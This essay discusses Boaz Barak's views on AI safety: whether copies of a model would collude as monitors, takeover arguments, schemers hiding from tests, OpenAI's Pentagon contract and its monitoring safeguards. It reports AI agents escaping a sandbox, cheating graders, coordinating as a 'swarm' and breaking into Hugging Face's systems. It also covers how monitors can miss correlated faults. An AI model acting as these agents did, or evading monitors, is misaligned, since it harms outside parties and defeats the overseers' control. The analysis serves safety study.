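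If monitors don't collude, developers can catch more faults by adding monitors and varying their prompts. If five monitors each miss a certain kind of fault 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all five miss it is 0.032 per cent (0.2⁵) when their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent when their errors are fully correlated.

Collusion would correlate the monitors' errors, and so would shared blind spots, which copies of one model probably have to some extent because they have the same training. Suppose that each monitor misses 20 per cent of faults overall, but that no copy of the model can recognise 5 per cent of the faults and the monitors err independently on the rest. Slightly over 5 per cent of faults would then get past all five monitors, more than 150 times as many as if all their errors were independent, and adding another hundred monitors would hardly help. Barak's idea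 of varying the prompts may reduce the overlap, but finding out by how much would require measuring how often monitors fail together.

Barak named two developments that would overturn his argument. The first is behaviour that researchers could explain only by persistent long-term goals that stay the same whether a model is acting, monitoring or doing anything else. He wants developers to watch for this throughout training and use. The second is companies no longer running many separate copies with limited information and instead deploying a single entity that knows everything and talks to everyone, which he thinks would be a bad idea.

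A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which increasingly capable AI systems end up deceiving their developers, thought Barak had drawn the distinction in the wrong place. An AI told to maximise profits might take power from its owners because power helps it make profits. That failure would come from the task itself and still be adversarial. Barak replied that he cares about adversaries that would defeat monitoring. This is a reasonable answer about monitoring, since a copy of the AI whose task is to report on the profit-maker has no obvious reason to protect it. But the profit-maker would be just as dangerous if the report came too late.

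Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had reported cases of a model trying to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Barak took the detection of these cases as a good sign and said that he was denying only widespread collusion. Their detection shows that monitors sometimes work, but is little evidence of how many cases the monitors missed. Agents can also cooperate without sharing a secret goal. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents with the same task organised their work through a shared message board, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that such channels make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals. Coordinating on a common task is different from a monitor covering up for the agent it watches, but Barak's argument is stronger if developers control how the copies communicate.

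### One chance or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers will have only one chance to align a superintelligence. They say any method has to be developed while AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and must still work once an AI is strong enough that any attempt would succeed. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Barak rejected this view as too "binary". He expects capabilities to grow continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. He also expects people to have better AI for defence and research as the dangerous systems improve.

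Defenders of the book replied that gradual progress does not remove the gap. They gave the example of testing a colleague as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. He might behave well in the town because the townspeople could still stop him. Barak answered that there would be many such colleagues, working as interns, then managers, then mayors. He argued that all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He added that a model would also have to identify with its successors and wait for one of them to take over. He expects misaligned systems to cause visible and increasingly severe harm long before a takeover.

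Some replies describe how the warnings might fail to appear. In one example, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI acts only when that chance reaches 23 per cent, so its developers would see nothing wrong for 22 days. Barak responded that with many copies, and several companies' models, some would probably give themselves away. Another commenter supposed that schemers become able to hide reliably while still far from capable of a takeover. Researchers could then study only the clumsier ones, and would have to hope that their methods also worked on the rest. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but thought that research on current models could still produce useful insights, including that the problem is getting worse.

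The most awkward objection came from one of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming. This researcher expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train against whatever they catch. That would look like progress, but each company would be patching problems just well enough to keep using its model, leaving misbehaviour that is harder to detect, then building a more capable model and repeating the process. When Barak said that each generation could be more aligned than the last, the *AI 2027* co-author similarly replied that tests cover only some kinds of misalignment, and the kinds they miss could be getting worse.

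In 2026 Barak used a differential equation to describe how misalignment might change, with m(t) as the misalignment of AI systems that help build their successors. He finds it hard to believe that dm/dt will be exactly zero, so m will either grow or shrink. He is optimistic that enough investment and good execution can make it shrink. He notes that a single number is a simplification. His critics' objection concerns what that number omits, since the misalignment that tests detect could fall while undetected misalignment grows.

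The number of chances also depends on speed. To show that recursive self-improvement would not happen in an instant, Barak imagined a model that takes eight months to train, a successor that takes four, another that takes two, and so on. All the models after the first would together take at most eight months. Continuous progress would then provide plenty of warnings but hardly any time to study them. In September 2025, Barak saw no sign that AI was on this path. He has never claimed that people will use the warnings well, and he wrote that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

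### The failures he fears

Barak's 2026 essay on how AI could go badly covers catastrophic misuse, loss of control, the concentration of power and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the sudden takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though he now thinks it less likely than he once did. If AI does go badly, he guesses the cause will be a "hot mess" of several lesser failures that combine, as they did before the First World War.

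In one scenario he sketched, people blame AI for job losses, the construction of data centres slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and bars the public from new models, so only the labs and the security services have the best AI. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

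All of this could happen without a misaligned superintelligence, and better alignment alone would not prevent it. Barak argues that technical safety work would still help, because it makes incidents rarer and lets companies keep offering strong models to the public. He worries more about models that developers keep to themselves, since failures are easier to overlook when few people use a system. A critic could object that wide release also gives terrorists access, but Barak argues that monitoring deters people whom a refusal would not. For example, a North Korean intelligence officer might risk a refusal from an American model, but not being found out.

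He has become more open to a pause. In 2022 he wrote that humanity would not halt its progress, and in March 2026 he still called a pause impractical. By July he thought that a verified pause should be among the policy options, and that the best reason for one was to let safety research catch up with capabilities. He still saw serious problems, since inspectors might be unable to tell alignment research from capabilities research, or training a model from running one, and a pause could protect the leading labs from competitors. But he wanted researchers to work on how to verify a pause.

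## His judgments of lab conduct, and OpenAI's record

Barak asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by its deeds, but outsiders often need insiders to tell them what those deeds are. An insider may go easy on a company that employs him and gives him its models to study. Barak also credits OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with feedback on his essay "Six Thoughts on AI Safety", while noting that Altman did not necessarily endorse its views, according to *Boaz Barak*, an index of what the blog Astral Codex Ten has published about him. Being close enough to Altman to get his comments may give Barak some influence, but may also make him reluctant to criticise.

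### Criticising a competitor

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and publicly posted racist and antisemitic messages. At about the same time, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). A system card is a lab's report on how it trained a model and what dangers it tested for.

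Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He complained that xAI had published neither a system card nor any information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He wrote on X that he had not wanted to comment because he worked at a competitor, but that "it's not about competition".

OpenAI's own record was patchy. It had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had also taken months to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is fair to point out this inconsistency, but it doesn't make Barak wrong. Grok 4 was xAI's most capable model, so xAI could not have used OpenAI's excuse. xAI later published its first model card and a risk management framework, though *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk.

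Anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card, so it hardly matters that Barak worked for a competitor when he complained. He also disclosed his interest at the start. But criticising a competitor is unlikely to have hurt him at OpenAI, and a better test of his candour came eight months later.

### The contract with the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model running on the US military's classified networks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

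On 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic (uses of its models that a company says it will not permit). He still wanted a deal for classified work, Axios reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The Pentagon then blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI signed its own contract hours later. Altman spent part of the weekend defending the decision on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good", Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

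OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, with safety software it controls, and security-cleared engineers and safety researchers would oversee their use. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and some of its limits go no further than existing rules. For example, it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.

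On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The addition closed an important gap, since the government can buy much information that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it is still open to dispute whether the prohibition covers surveillance that officials describe as a by-product of something else.

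Barak (2026) gave the deal qualified support the next day in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He would have preferred AI companies to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying. If some company had to do such work, he wrote, "I'd prefer it not to be my own company." He wished that the deal had come about under different circumstances, and called the possible designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk "terrible". OpenAI also opposed the designation, so he risked little by criticizing it. He took a greater risk by publicly wishing that his employer had stayed out of this kind of work, although he expressed this as a regret and did not ask OpenAI to withdraw.

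He supported the deal mainly because he thought it might get labs to take AI's threat to democracy more seriously. Authoritarian governments have needed large numbers of people to spy on their citizens; in East Germany, he noted, one per cent of the population served as informants. Obedient AI could replace them. He imagined the leaders of a tax agency ordering its AI agents to audit their political enemies. Each agent would see only its own case, so even a well-aligned one might not detect the political motive. Barak wants companies to test for this danger and report on it as they do for biological weapons, and he thought the publicity around the contract gave them a chance to start.

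He gave the weapons clause less credit. A drone has to keep working when an enemy jams its connection, so he never thought a large model in the cloud was likely to fly one. He thought OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, and wanted very extensive safety testing before that happened. He thought it was too soon to know whether the safeguards would be good enough.

### Would the red lines hold?

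The Department can change many of the rules the contract relies on. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* found this dubious on the public evidence, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, argued that the legal language OpenAI had shared offered almost no protection.

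Barak thought people were paying too much attention to "legalese", and that the contract mattered mainly as a shared understanding of what the models would be used for. A LessWrong commenter replied that a tenant and a landlord may both understand that the landlord will fix the dishwasher, but the tenant needs a lease if the landlord doesn't fix it. The commenter saw no reason to expect good faith from the Department after its treatment of Anthropic. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but the commenter cited Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, who pointed out that government contractors usually have no such right.

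In the comments on *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak conceded that the wording would matter in court. He thought a court case highly unlikely, but said that if the government did try mass surveillance, a case would be a good way to expose it. This assumes that somebody would find out, which is much harder when the work is classified.

He put more trust in technical safeguards. For mass surveillance, the government would need to use jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, on a large scale without anyone noticing. If a monitor has only a 0.1 per cent chance of flagging each forbidden query, the chance that it flags none of 10,000 independent queries is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

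Another commenter worried that the government would not need jailbreaks, because a surveillance query can look just like ordinary data analysis. If the monitor flags innocent queries at the same 0.1 per cent rate, it will raise about ten alarms in 10,000 queries whether or not the government is spying, so OpenAI could not use the alarms to detect spying. OpenAI might also keep no record of the queries, which would make patterns harder to find. The commenter thought that even 50 per cent confidence in OpenAI's ability to stop a determined Department would be hard to justify, and asked Barak for his own estimate.

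Barak agreed that the problem would require different methods from biological and cyber threats, though he thought the same general process of testing and mitigation would work. He was glad that the intelligence agencies were excluded for now, because their legitimate work would be harder to distinguish from abuse. He does not seem to have given a number. The technical safeguards also add little to the contract unless OpenAI is allowed to block some lawful uses. OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety software suggests that it is, but the published excerpts don't settle the matter.

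A commenter asked Barak whether he had read the full contract, and he does not appear to have answered. Another asked whether the weapons ban he had described was new, since OpenAI's announcement contained nothing so broad. Barak replied that he would not go beyond the company's blog post. His conflict of interest is most serious here. He was free to say he disliked parts of the deal, but readers could not tell whether his optimism was based on terms they had not seen or on the same excerpts they had.

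### Calls to quit, or to work badly

Some critics thought the contract discredited alignment work itself. One accused Barak of staying at a lab that was helping the government fight an unpopular war in Iran. Barak replied that OpenAI was not helping with that war, because its deployment had not begun, and that he would not describe himself as "OK" with such a use. He still saw a difference between an elected government doing something he disagreed with, including going to war, and a government using AI to stay in power indefinitely. The critic, who was not American, answered that alignment was supposed to benefit all of humanity and that Barak was now mainly concerned with protecting Americans from their own government.

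A real limit of Barak's position is its treatment of spying on foreigners, which the contract's surveillance red line does not cover. He considers it less dangerous than domestic surveillance because a government has unique power over its own people. That is a sensible way to rank the risks, but it gives foreigners little reassurance.

The same critic argued that people who align AI to its owners should quit. The critic reasoned that a company is willing to accept a certain level of risk, so if researchers gave it a better alignment method, it would speed up until its own risk returned to that level. People outside the company, who bear some of the risk but get none of the profit, would end up worse off. The strength of this objection depends on whether companies really do offset all of each safety gain by speeding up, and the critic's evidence was mostly the history of reinforcement learning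 from human feedback.

Another LessWrong post from that period urged OpenAI's staff in general to stop doing good work rather than resign, for instance by overlooking bugs and not reviewing code written by AI. Its author argued that Altman had abandoned the company's original mission and did not deserve their best efforts. Many readers objected that this was dishonest and that employees who think their company is harmful should leave. Some accepted doing no more than the job requires but opposed sabotage. Readers also disagreed about the effects: one thought that worse work at the leading labs would delay dangerous AI, while another feared that it would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

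Alignment is a particularly bad place to try this, because a flawed safety measure can hurt people who have nothing to do with OpenAI. Trying it would also make things worse now in the hope of improving them later, an approach Barak distrusts. An employee who can no longer defend the company would do better to resign.

### A breach after the assurance

Barak's comment that people across OpenAI had heard the warning shots has no visible date and names no incidents. Its position among his LessWrong comments suggests that he wrote it in spring 2026, before he published *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur* (2026) on 30 May. He may have meant smaller incidents, such as models cheating on their tasks, but probably not the most serious one on OpenAI's record, which happened in July.

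That month, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit software flaws.

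OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents behaved as they did. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. Most of them already had the answer they needed, by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without any effect on their scores.

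The timing is awkward for Barak, because within weeks or months of his assurance that the company had heard its warnings, a much more specific warning failed to reach the people who needed it. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May, during training. By late May an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests.

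Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, in a separate test, a second internal model gained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Nolan's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that outside experts called the breach a wake-up call. OpenAI described it as a "warning shot".

The details give some support to Barak's emphasis on detection. The agents had written much of their plan into their reasoning, where a monitor could read it. When OpenAI rechecked the training records with improved monitors, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, which it could have learned earlier. The breach fits less well with his argument that copies of a model do not collude, because agents with different tasks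 helped one another and some set aside their own tasks to serve what they called the "swarm". However, none of them had the job of monitoring the others.

### The pause and the outside investigation

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It had promised in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to pause development at that level. On 18 August it said it had stopped some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

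Some of the work stayed halted for longer. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that it restarted a large training run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements.

The pause is the best evidence so far that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety. Stopping frontier training is a serious sacrifice for a company in a race, and OpenAI kept a promise that it could have tried to reinterpret. But the pause was short, and it came after the company's models had broken into another firm. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same. The pause is also consistent with the critic's view that companies hold their own risk constant, since such a company would slow down when risk rose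 and speed up once it had better safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, so it is also uncertain whether the same promise will bind it in future.

Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated how the models had behaved in the breach, and published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more strictly and using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning.

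According to OpenAI's own timeline, the security alert that led the company to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after they had begun running code on Hugging Face's servers. The delay reflects badly on OpenAI because monitoring is the kind of protection Barak values most.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that timeline and working with outside researchers who reported separately. If it keeps allowing such investigations, the public will depend less on what employees such as Barak feel able to say.

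It is unclear who inside OpenAI pushed for any of these measures, and no public account seems to credit Barak. An influential alignment team would help explain them, but so would embarrassment over the breach and the prospect of regulation.
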